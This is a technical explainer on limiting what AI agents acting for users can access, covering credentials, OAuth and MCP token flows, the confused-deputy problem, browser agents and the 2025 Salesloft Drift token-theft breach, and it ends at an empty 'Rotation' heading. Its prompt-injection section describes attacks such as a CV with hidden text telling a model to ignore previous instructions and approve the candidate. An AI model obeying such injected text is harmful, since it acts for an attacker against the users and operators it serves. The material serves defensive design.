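# Authorisation and credential design for AI agents acting on behalf of users

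## Agents, users and the three places where access is limited

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is any function the program makes available to the model, such as one that searches a shop's orders or pays out a refund. Many agents work for external users, meaning people outside the organisation that runs the service, such as the shop's customers. A customer may see their own orders and perhaps change a delivery address, but may not access anyone else's records. Authorisation design for agents is the engineering work of keeping an agent within these limits while it acts for the user.

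Engineers can limit an agent's access in three places. They can restrict its credentials, which are secrets or signed tokens that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. They can restrict its roles and tools. Or they can write rules into the database itself, which applies them to each query. All of these methods are older than language models, and some of the theory dates from the 1970s. The new part is that a language model chooses the next action and reads text from strangers.

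### From a request to a tool call

In this example, a shop's support agent serves Ana, customer 17. Ana has logged in on the shop's website and asks for a refund of 60 euros on order 1041. The shop lets the agent refund up to 100 euros. To deal with complaints, the agent also reads support tickets, which anyone can write, including people who have never bought anything from the shop.

The model inside the agent only produces text. The program around it sends the model a long prompt containing the shop's instructions, Ana's message and a list of the available tools. The model may output a reply to Ana, or a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the order-lookup tool with the number 1041. If the output names a tool, the program makes the call to the shop's order system, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026),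 in *Delegation Without Trust*, call this a plan–act–observe loop. It repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another call. For Ana, the agent might look up the order, read the tickets about it, issue the refund and write her a message.

In conventional software, a programmer fixes which function calls which, so a reviewer can read the code and work out what it will touch. An agent's user supplies only a goal, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, and the agent chooses operations as results come in. Two routes to the same goal can need different permissions. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Permission to read the records does not cover that disclosure. Similarly, an agent may have a tool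 on its list but not be allowed to use it in a given case.

Each call to the order system needs a credential, which is usually not Ana's. Like every other customer, she has an account on the website but not in the shop's database. The shop's software logs in to the database with a service account, which belongs to a program. Because the agent serves all customers, the service account can read and refund any of their orders.

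Ordinary web shops have long worked this way, which is tolerable because a programmer wrote the code that restricts each query to the logged-in customer. With an agent, the model fills in the query. The service account has the shop's authority, which is far wider than Ana's, so something between the model's output and the data has to apply Ana's limits again.

Dantuluri and Sundi think that common practice leaves this out. They say agent frameworks (the libraries developers use to build agents) give tools long-lived bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and rely on the model's own reasoning to allow or block sensitive actions. Both work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but their description of the problem is fair.

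### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. This vocabulary goes back at least to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that security engineers still draw on. It also supplied the word "principal" for an entity that a system grants access to and can hold accountable. A principal can be a person, a program or, now, an agent.

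Authentication can fail even when the permission rules are sensible. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who earned over 50,000 dollars in bug bounties from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots. Many such chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on a message, so a chatbot treated his request as a real customer's. He also typed a simple instruction into the chat, and the chatbot wrote and sent what amounted to a phishing email from the company's own trusted address. It is reasonable to let a chatbot send customers their transcripts, but this one had misidentified who was asking.

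Authorisation can also fail when the login is valid. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine a physician who uses an agent for diagnostic recommendations in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with basic credentials that don't state its limits. The portal therefore treats it as having a physician's full capabilities and opens all patient records, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end. A stronger password would not have helped, because the portal would still have had no information about the agent's limits.

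An agent also adds a second identity to check. The shop needs to know that a request comes from its own support agent and that the agent is working for customer 17. If only the agent's identity reaches the database, Ana's request looks the same there as anybody else's. Zhou and Zhang use "grant" for the part of a user's authority that passes to the agent for a task, within the limits the organisation sets. Ana can pass on authority only over her own order, and the shop sets the 100-euro limit.

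### Credentials, roles and database rules

A credential, such as a password or an access token, is what a service checks to decide whether to accept a program's requests, and for which kinds of operation. A token can carry scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation it permits, such as reading orders or issuing refunds. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a service issue such tokens to programs that act for a user. Scopes tend to be coarse, so a token that permits refunds will usually permit them on any order.

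Roles limit access to the operations a job requires. Under role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to named roles and roles to principals, instead of setting permissions for each principal separately. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A flight boarding agent may also print the full passenger list, which the airline withholds from reservation staff so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. For AI agents, the counterpart is often a list of permitted tools. A support role might include the refund tool but not the one that deletes accounts. The role alone does not distinguish Ana's order 1041 from a neighbour's order 1042.

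Database rules can limit access to individual records. Row-level security is a set of rules that determine, for each row, whether the current database role may read or change it. With a suitable rule, an agent acting for Ana, who is customer 17, would get only her orders even if it queried all the shop's orders. For this to work, the database must get the customer's identity from a reliable source.

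### Two principles from 1975 and a lost billing file

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and two of them recur in nearly all later work on agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also helps with auditing, because when a privilege is misused, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it.

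Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This includes access during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Systems often save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, but this is questionable because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since. Engineers now use the term enforcement point for the component that every request must pass through and that can refuse it.

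Both principles need some work before they apply to agents. Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires, but as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent may discover which resource or tool it needs only after it has begun. Complete mediation gets harder when one action by an agent triggers effects in several tools and outside services, each of which would need its own check. Even if the shop limited the service account to what support work requires, the account could still open every customer's orders, since support work means serving every customer. Least privilege for the agent's whole job therefore allows much more access than least privilege for Ana's request.

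Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, is a short memoir about what can go wrong in that gap. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Any user could run it and could name a file to receive debugging output.
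2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX.
3. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
4. A user came to know that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
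5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found a program with a licence to write in SYSX and allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had permission to write to BILL, and it used that permission on the instructions of someone who lacked it. Such a program is called a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority but is tricked into using it for someone who doesn't.

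The obvious fixes do not work. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but someone would have to revise the compiler every time another sensitive file appeared. In Hardy's view, the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, the staff would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

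The compiler used its licence to write statistics and the user's rights to write debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which authority a given write relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two. This would have stopped the write to BILL, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting.

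Hardy's preferred answer was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass it to the compiler as the output file.

The shop's support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's authority through the service account, and it takes requests from Ana, who has little authority of her own. If somebody types 1042 and the agent looks up that order, the database allows the query because it comes from a legitimate account that is permitted to run it.

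### Prompt injection and the untrusted model

Tymshare's programmers knew whose purpose each line of the compiler served, but nobody can reliably tell whose purpose a language model is serving, because of prompt injection. In this attack, text that the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The developers' instruction and the candidate's CV go into the same prompt. If the CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, the model may do so. This is the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process.

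The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent that attack with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

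Filters offer limited protection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attacks have come to resemble the tricks con artists play on people. It reproduces a 2025 email that looks like a routine note about restructuring but tells the reader's assistant that it is fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles. The email worked in half of OpenAI's tests. To catch it, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

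How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which all 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which tool call to aim for, advantages that real attackers mostly would not have. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), the average success rate was 19.6% across a mix of fairly recent models and some as old as Claude 3 Haiku. The rates are falling. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5: no successes in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

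Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200). This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can write 200 support tickets with very little effort.

Security engineers therefore tend to design as if the attacker already controlled the model's output. Under Dantuluri and Sundi's test, the untrusted-model property, a system passes only if an agent cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it even when the attacker controls all of its output. David C similarly advises designers to ask for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. An agent's reach is the set of actions it could carry out with the credentials it holds if it were fully hijacked. Better training makes hijacking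 less likely but does not change the agent's reach.

OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the controls that a human in the same job would have. For example, a company expects that customers will sometimes mislead its support staff, so it has other systems cap the refunds that any one customer can get. OpenAI recommends such controls even though it reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human agent does. Tight limits do have a drawback, since an agent that must discover what it needs along the way can do less when its permissions are narrow.

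Under this assumption, an agent can still use what strangers write. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence a decision and a source with the authority to approve one. The shop's agent can learn from a ticket that the parcel for order 1041 arrived broken, which is a good reason to look into Ana's claim. The next ticket may contain an instruction to refund 100 euros on a different order, an amount within the agent's limit.

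## Delegation by token: OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

A token that names Ana would let the order system detect when the agent strays from her orders, and OAuth is the usual way to produce one. OAuth was originally designed to let a person give one company's program access to an account at another company without handing over a password. South and colleagues describe the typical case as a user who wants an online calendar to read an itinerary from an airline.

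Many agents now use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The fifth release, dated 28 July 2026, adds little to the access rules. Earlier versions already had the OAuth flow, and this one tightens it in six places, according to Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026).

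### The four parties

Suppose Ana says the parcel for order 1041 arrived broken. The courier, a separate company, photographed it on her doorstep, and she can see the picture in her courier account. The courier runs an MCP server, a program that offers the courier's functions to agents as tools. The shop's agent needs the photo before it pays the refund.

OAuth has a name for each party. Ana is the resource owner, the person who can grant access to the records. The shop's agent is the client, the program that asks for access. The courier's MCP server is the resource server, which holds the records and accepts or refuses tokens. The courier's login service is the authorisation server, which asks Ana for consent and issues the tokens.

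The client is the ordinary program around the language model, not the model itself. It can keep the token in its own memory and attach it to requests, so the token never has to appear in the model's prompt, where injected text could cause the model to reveal it.

### From consent to token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the part of the specification that covers access, sets out a flow that would work like this for Ana's photo:

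1. The agent calls the courier's MCP server without a token. The server refuses with status 401, the web's code for a request that lacks authorisation. Its reply gives the address of a document describing the server and, usually, the scopes the call needs, here `deliveries:read`.
2. The agent reads that document to find out which authorisation server issues tokens for this MCP server. It then fetches the authorisation server's own description, which lists its addresses and features.
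3. The agent needs a client ID, by which the authorisation server will recognise it. The two companies may have arranged one in advance. Otherwise the ID can be a web address where the shop publishes a description of its agent.
4. The agent generates a random secret and computes a hash of it. It opens the courier's consent page in Ana's browser and passes along the hash, the scopes and the address of the MCP server.
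5. Ana logs in with the courier and approves. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the shop with a short-lived code.
6. The agent sends the code and the secret straight to the authorisation server, again with the address of the MCP server. The authorisation server checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
7. The agent puts the access token in the header of every request to the courier's MCP server.

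The shop never sees Ana's courier password. But the code in step 5 travels through her browser, where another program might intercept it, and this is why the agent made up a secret in step 4. The technique is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The secret is the verifier, and the hash is the challenge:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

SHA-256 is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. An attacker who has seen both the code and the challenge therefore still cannot produce the verifier, which the authorisation server requires before issuing a token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the agent to stop if the authorisation server does not advertise PKCE support.

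The same document recommends short-lived access tokens, so that a leaked one soon becomes useless. When the access token expires, the agent can use the refresh token to get another without asking Ana again. Tabata expects this to matter more for agents than for ordinary apps, because an agent may keep working long after the user has gone. But a stolen refresh token is more useful to an attacker than a stolen access token, because it can be used to get new access tokens. The authorisation server must therefore regularly replace the refresh tokens of clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as a phone app.

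An agent may deal with many authorisation servers, and an attacker could control one of them. In a mix-up attack, that server gets the agent to send it a code that an honest server issued. To counter this, the July version has the agent record the authorisation server's name before it opens the browser, and the agent must discard the response in step 5 if it carries a different name. However, the specification only recommends that authorisation servers include their name, so the agent still accepts a response without one if the server never promised to include it. The changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists a related rule that forbids an agent to reuse its client credentials with a different authorisation server.

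### One token for one service

The agent gives the MCP server's address in steps 4 and 6 as the resource parameter, which comes from the internet standard RFC 8707. The parameter protects against an attack in which every screen Ana sees is genuine.

Suppose the agent also connects to a parcel-comparison tool with a dishonest operator. When the agent asks where to get a token, the tool names the courier's authorisation server. Ana sees the courier's real login page and approves. The agent then sends the new token to the comparison tool, and the operator tries to use it to access the courier's MCP server.

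With the resource parameter, the agent asks for a token to use at the comparison tool. The authorisation server can refuse, or it can write the tool's address into the token as its audience, meaning the one service that should accept it. The courier's MCP server must check the audience of every token and reject those meant for any other service, so the operator cannot use the token there.

Under the Model Context Protocol, agents must send the parameter even to authorisation servers that ignore it, but the protection exists only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Otherwise, the MCP server must verify some other way that a token was meant for it. A developer who finds that legitimate tokens have no audience will be tempted to switch the check off.

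If the courier keeps its photos in a separate archive with its own access rules, the MCP server must act as a client itself and get a separate token for the archive. The specification forbids the simpler approach of forwarding the token it got from the agent, which is called token passthrough. Passthrough would work only if the archive accepted tokens issued for another service, and that would defeat the purpose of the audience check.

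Such a server can also become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If it uses one fixed client ID at the archive for all the agents it serves, the archive cannot tell them apart, and Ana's consent to one agent could let another gain access without her approval. An MCP server that does this must ask for her consent to each newly registered client before it forwards the client's request.

### Trading one token for another

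*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to get that separate token. A program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for. It may add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act, and it can state which service and scopes it needs. If the server approves, it returns a new token. In the standard's example, a front-end server exchanges a user's token for one that works only at a back-end service and expires after 60 seconds.

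The shop can use the same exchange in place of its service account. Ana's login gives the website a token, and the agent has a credential of its own. The agent presents both and asks for a token for the order system. Decoded, the result might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "order-system",
  "sub": "customer-17",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796472000,
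  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

Each line is a claim. The issuer (`iss`) is the shop's authorisation server, the audience (`aud`) is the order system, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The subject (`sub`) is Ana, and the actor (`act`) is the agent working for her. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so the model cannot change customer 17 to customer 18 without invalidating the signature.

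If the order system shows and changes only the orders of the customer in `sub`, the stranger's malicious ticket can do much less harm. The agent may obey the instruction to refund somebody else's order, but the order system will reject the request. It will still allow a refund on another of Ana's orders, because the token covers all of them. The token also doesn't contain the 100-euro limit.

Without the last claim, the same token would be an impersonation token, and the order system could not distinguish the agent from Ana. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token records both parties. Either kind of token can be narrow or broad, short-lived or long-lived, and either can confine the agent to Ana's records. With the extra information in a delegation token, the order system could let Ana change her delivery address but refuse the same change from the agent, or apply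 the 100-euro limit only when an agent is acting. After an incident, investigators could tell from the logs which refunds Ana had requested herself.

Impersonation is easier to get than delegation, though. A program that sends only a subject token cannot receive a delegation token, and one that also sends an actor token may still not receive one. The authorisation server decides that, as well as whether this agent may act for this customer. Ana's token can list permitted actors in a claim called `may_act`, which the server can use in making the second decision. Jones and colleagues warn that the server should authenticate the program making the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for more tokens.

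The exchange creates no firm link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Ana's original token does not necessarily cancel the agent's. A 60-second lifetime makes this tolerable. If the order system then exchanges the token again to reach a payment service, the order system becomes the current actor, and the support agent moves into a second `act` claim nested inside the first. The standard allows the payment service to base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. The payment service can log that an AI agent started the chain of calls, but the standard does not let it refuse the payment for that reason.

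### Drafts that put the agent into the consent

In the basic flow, Ana consents to a client, which may contain several agents. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed naming the agent as well. Senarath works at WSO2, a software company.

The client sends Ana to the consent page with an extra parameter that identifies the agent. The page should show her the client, the agent and the scopes. If she approves, the authorisation server issues an authorisation code tied to that user, client and agent. To redeem the code, the client must also present the agent's own token, and the authorisation server checks that this is the agent Ana approved. The resulting access token has Ana as its subject and the agent in `act`. The proposal's main advantage over plain token exchange is that Ana sees the agent's name, yet the May 2025 text makes this optional by stating only that the authorisation server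 "MAY" display a consent screen.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises OAuth. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The last version, Dissanayaka and Senarath's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), appeared in August 2025 and expired on 26 February 2026.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, want to replace the scopes as well. The agent asks for permission by submitting a rule in Rego, a programming language for access policies. A rule might let the agent add goods to a cart if the amount is at most 50 dollars. The authorisation server checks that the rule is safe to run, shows the user what it means and asks for confirmation. It then issues a token that contains or points to the rule, together with a signed record of the text the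 user saw and how she confirmed it. The resource server runs the rule on each request's actual values. Liu, Zhu and colleagues trust the agent's program but not the language model inside it, so the rule must hold whatever the model produces.

This would let the shop put its 100-euro limit into the token, which ordinary scopes don't do well. The difficulty is then making the text shown to the user match the code. In the draft's own examples, the rule permits amounts up to and including 50 dollars, while the text for the user reads "Add items under $50 to cart". This difference is trivial, but Ana cannot read Rego, so she could not spot a larger one, and a signature on the text proves only that she saw it. The framework also depends on six other specifications, all of which were still drafts when it was published. It is itself an individual draft, dated 6 July 2026, that no working group has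 backed, and it expires on 7 January 2027.

In January 2025, South and colleagues had proposed a different design with three tokens. The first is the ordinary identity token that a user gets when logging in through a service such as Google's. The second describes the agent and can include its limitations, information the telemedicine portal lacked. The third is a delegation token that refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. The user signs this token, whereas in most OAuth designs the authorisation server does. Any service could then verify that Ana herself had granted the authority, though she would need a signing key or a provider that keeps one for her.

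The paper also considers how Ana would express the limits. Plain language is convenient but too vague to enforce, since people disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". The paper proposes that a language model translate her wishes into formal rules about files, databases or websites, which she would review before they took effect. This has the same weak point as the Rego design, and the paper leaves the reliability of the translation to future work. It is a research proposal, and the later drafts have kept to tokens that the authorisation server issues.

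Another draft, *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), proposed a new way for agents to obtain tokens but expired in April 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines existing mechanisms without defining any new claims, and expires in March 2027. None of these proposals is a standard, so an organisation that builds on one today may have to rebuild.

### Where the protection runs out

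Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow the OAuth flow if they support authorisation. Many other MCP servers run on the user's own computer and exchange text with the agent through standard input and output (STDIO), the channels local programs use to pass data to each other. The specification advises against the OAuth flow for these servers and has them take credentials from the environment instead, which is the set of settings a program receives when it starts.

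There is a case for this, since a local program already runs with its user's rights on that machine. But the credential is often a key that somebody pasted into a settings file, and nobody sees a consent page. The checks described above do not apply, so the service that issued the key alone determines whether it has an expiry date, a narrow scope or an audience.

Where the flow applies, its scopes are still coarse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, note that a scope cannot limit a research assistant to 100 papers an hour. A service can define finer scopes, but in their example of a home with hundreds of devices, this produces a consent page with thousands of entries. MCP partly addresses this by allowing a server to decide which scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments. The shop could require an extra scope for refunds above 100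 euros, for example. But someone would have to program that rule into the server, so most of the protection would come from the server's own code.

Permissions also tend to build up. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server returns a 403 error naming the missing scope. The agent should then request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before, to avoid losing permissions that other operations need. Over a long task, the agent accumulates every scope that any step required, so an attacker who hijacks it near the end gains the most access. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would require dropping each scope after use, but the flow has no step for that.

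The user is supposed to refuse requests that look wrong, but Chen and colleagues doubt that she can. In their example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon she sees a consent page with a request to allow `parks.book` and `calendar.write`. Nothing on the page mentions the picnic, she cannot ask which park or what it costs, and the page is hard to tell from a phishing attempt. South and colleagues add that people who see many such prompts start to approve them without reading them.

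A more basic problem with the `act` claim is that services may not read it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) reports that many deployments infer the actor from the client ID instead, which fails when one client contains several agents or when a request passes through an intermediary. A service also has no standard way to announce that it understands the claim. *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, also by McGuinness, describes the ecosystem as treating the actor as optional. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a survey finding, but it is consistent with how the tokens work, since services normally ignore claims they don't recognise. At a service that ignores `act`, a delegation token has the same effect as an impersonation token.

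McGuinness's draft would require each actor's name to be accompanied by the system that assigned it, recommend labelling the kind of actor, such as an AI agent, and let services advertise their support. Its expiry date was 1 November 2026. Even if every service adopted the draft, each service's own policy would still determine whether a given agent may act for a given user.

### Browser agents and the user's own login

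OAuth needs the service to cooperate. The courier has to run an authorisation server, define scopes and check tokens. A browser agent avoids this by working in a browser where the user has already logged in, clicking through pages as she would. The site recognises her by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, including the requests the agent triggers.

In token-exchange terms, this is impersonation with all of the user's rights. Ana cannot let the agent view her orders but withhold her saved payment card unless the browser's maker has built in that limit, and the site cannot rely on a limit it doesn't control. The site also has no reliable record of which clicks were hers. Chen and colleagues describe a user whose research assistant downloads hundreds of papers through his subscription. The database operator mistakes the traffic for an attack and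 locks the account, so the user loses access too.

The design's one clear advantage over the shop's service account is that a hijacked browser agent cannot open another customer's orders, although it can do anything Ana can do on the shop's website. The design also works on sites that offer no interface for agents, which is most of its appeal.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant, in a dispute over whose permission counts when an agent uses a customer's account. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the browser on the user's computer, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions on where to go next. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to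 Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports Amazon's complaint that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon argued that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

In an OAuth flow, the user gives permission on the consent page, and the service gives permission by running that page and accepting the client. A browser agent has only the user's permission. On 9 March 2026, a district court held that this was probably not enough and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity over its agent's access to Amazon. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the appeals court reasoned that the user accesses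 Amazon with the tool's help, so Perplexity probably does not "access" Amazon's computers. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the Assistant and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). These decisions settle only whether Amazon can keep the Assistant out during the lawsuit. Retail Insight Network reported that the August panel also limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general rule on AI agents or on their makers' liability under other laws.

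## Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

With OAuth, the shop doesn't handle Ana's courier password, but it still has to store the token it gets instead. A company that runs an agent for hundreds of businesses stores tokens for all of them. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, stored such tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that handles sales enquiries. Many of its customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of clients, deals and support cases. In August 2025 an intruder used the tokens for these connections to copy the records.

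### From a code repository to the customers' data

The intrusion began months earlier at GitHub, a site where companies keep their source code. According to Salesloft's account in The Hacker News (2025), an intruder with access to its GitHub account downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Between March and June the intruder also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder then got into Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which held customers' OAuth tokens. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft did not say how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The security firm SpecterOps points out in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled the GitHub account could also get into AWS.

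According to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder was exporting large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The published queries first count a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then fetch user details and up to 10,000 cases at once. The intruder searched the copied data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's analysts think that collecting such credentials was the main purpose. Support cases can contain them because people asking for technical help paste in their settings. Some affected companies reported that their support records contained passwords and API keys, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data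 theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE.

Google told the news site CyberScoop that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, and that the attacks stopped (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesloft believed at the time that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August Google reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

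Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group told CyberScoop that the breach had potentially affected over 700 organisations, the figure usually cited. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The true number is probably between 22 and 700, because Larsen's figure counts potential victims and companies that have said nothing may or may not have lost data.

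### Why the tokens were enough

When a customer connected Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logged in and approved the connection. Salesforce could check a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, at that point. It did not repeat these checks when Drift later presented the token, because a token is meant to let a program work while the user is away. Drift's tokens were bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so Salesforce accepted them from the intruder too. Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, adds that the traffic looked like that of an ordinary integration, which made firewalls and malware scanners useless.

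The OAuth protections described earlier would not have helped. PKCE protects the authorisation code that passes through the browser, and the intruder didn't need one. The stolen tokens would also have passed an audience check, because they were meant for Salesforce and the intruder used them there. No published account of the breach involves prompt injection, so a language model that resisted it would not have protected the customers either.

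Foulger, who works for Darktrace, a company that sells software for detecting unusual activity, describes signs of the theft at two of its customers. At one, an account logged in through Drift from an unfamiliar address while its user was active elsewhere. At the other, the intruder logged in, queried the support cases, started an export job and deleted a job, all within a minute. Darktrace's software flagged the account for disabling, but that customer had configured it to wait for a person's approval.

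### One store, hundreds of customers

Each customer had its own connection to Drift, but Salesloft kept the tokens together. According to Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst quoted by CyberScoop, a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. SpecterOps thinks most customers saw Drift as just an approved app inside Salesforce. But the security of their Salesforce data also depended on Salesloft's AWS environment, which they could neither inspect nor control.

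Most software vendors connect to their customers' Microsoft accounts with one application and one credential for all of them, according to Fernando's *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know*. In October 2026 an attacker obtained such a credential from ConnectWise, whose backup service copies companies' Microsoft 365 data. The service needs read access to copy mailboxes and files and write access to restore them, so the attacker got both. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that the attacker moved from one customer to the next within seconds, with no user, device or second factor involved. The count of affected customers later rose to 173.

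### Shorter lifetimes

Shorter-lived access tokens alone would have changed very little at Drift because, as The Hacker News reports, the intruder also had refresh tokens. Limiting the refresh tokens would have done more. If every connection had expired after a week unless the customer approved it again, the intruder could not have used the same stolen tokens for the whole campaign. But each customer's administrator would have had to approve Drift every week, which encourages the careless approvals that South and colleagues describe. A week is also ample time for theft, since Darktrace's second case shows that an attacker can start an export within a minute of logging in.

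A server can avoid storing long-lived tokens by requesting a short-lived one for each task, like the 60-second tokens in Jones and colleagues' exchange. But it still needs its own credential to request them, and an intruder who takes that credential can request tokens too.

### Rotation

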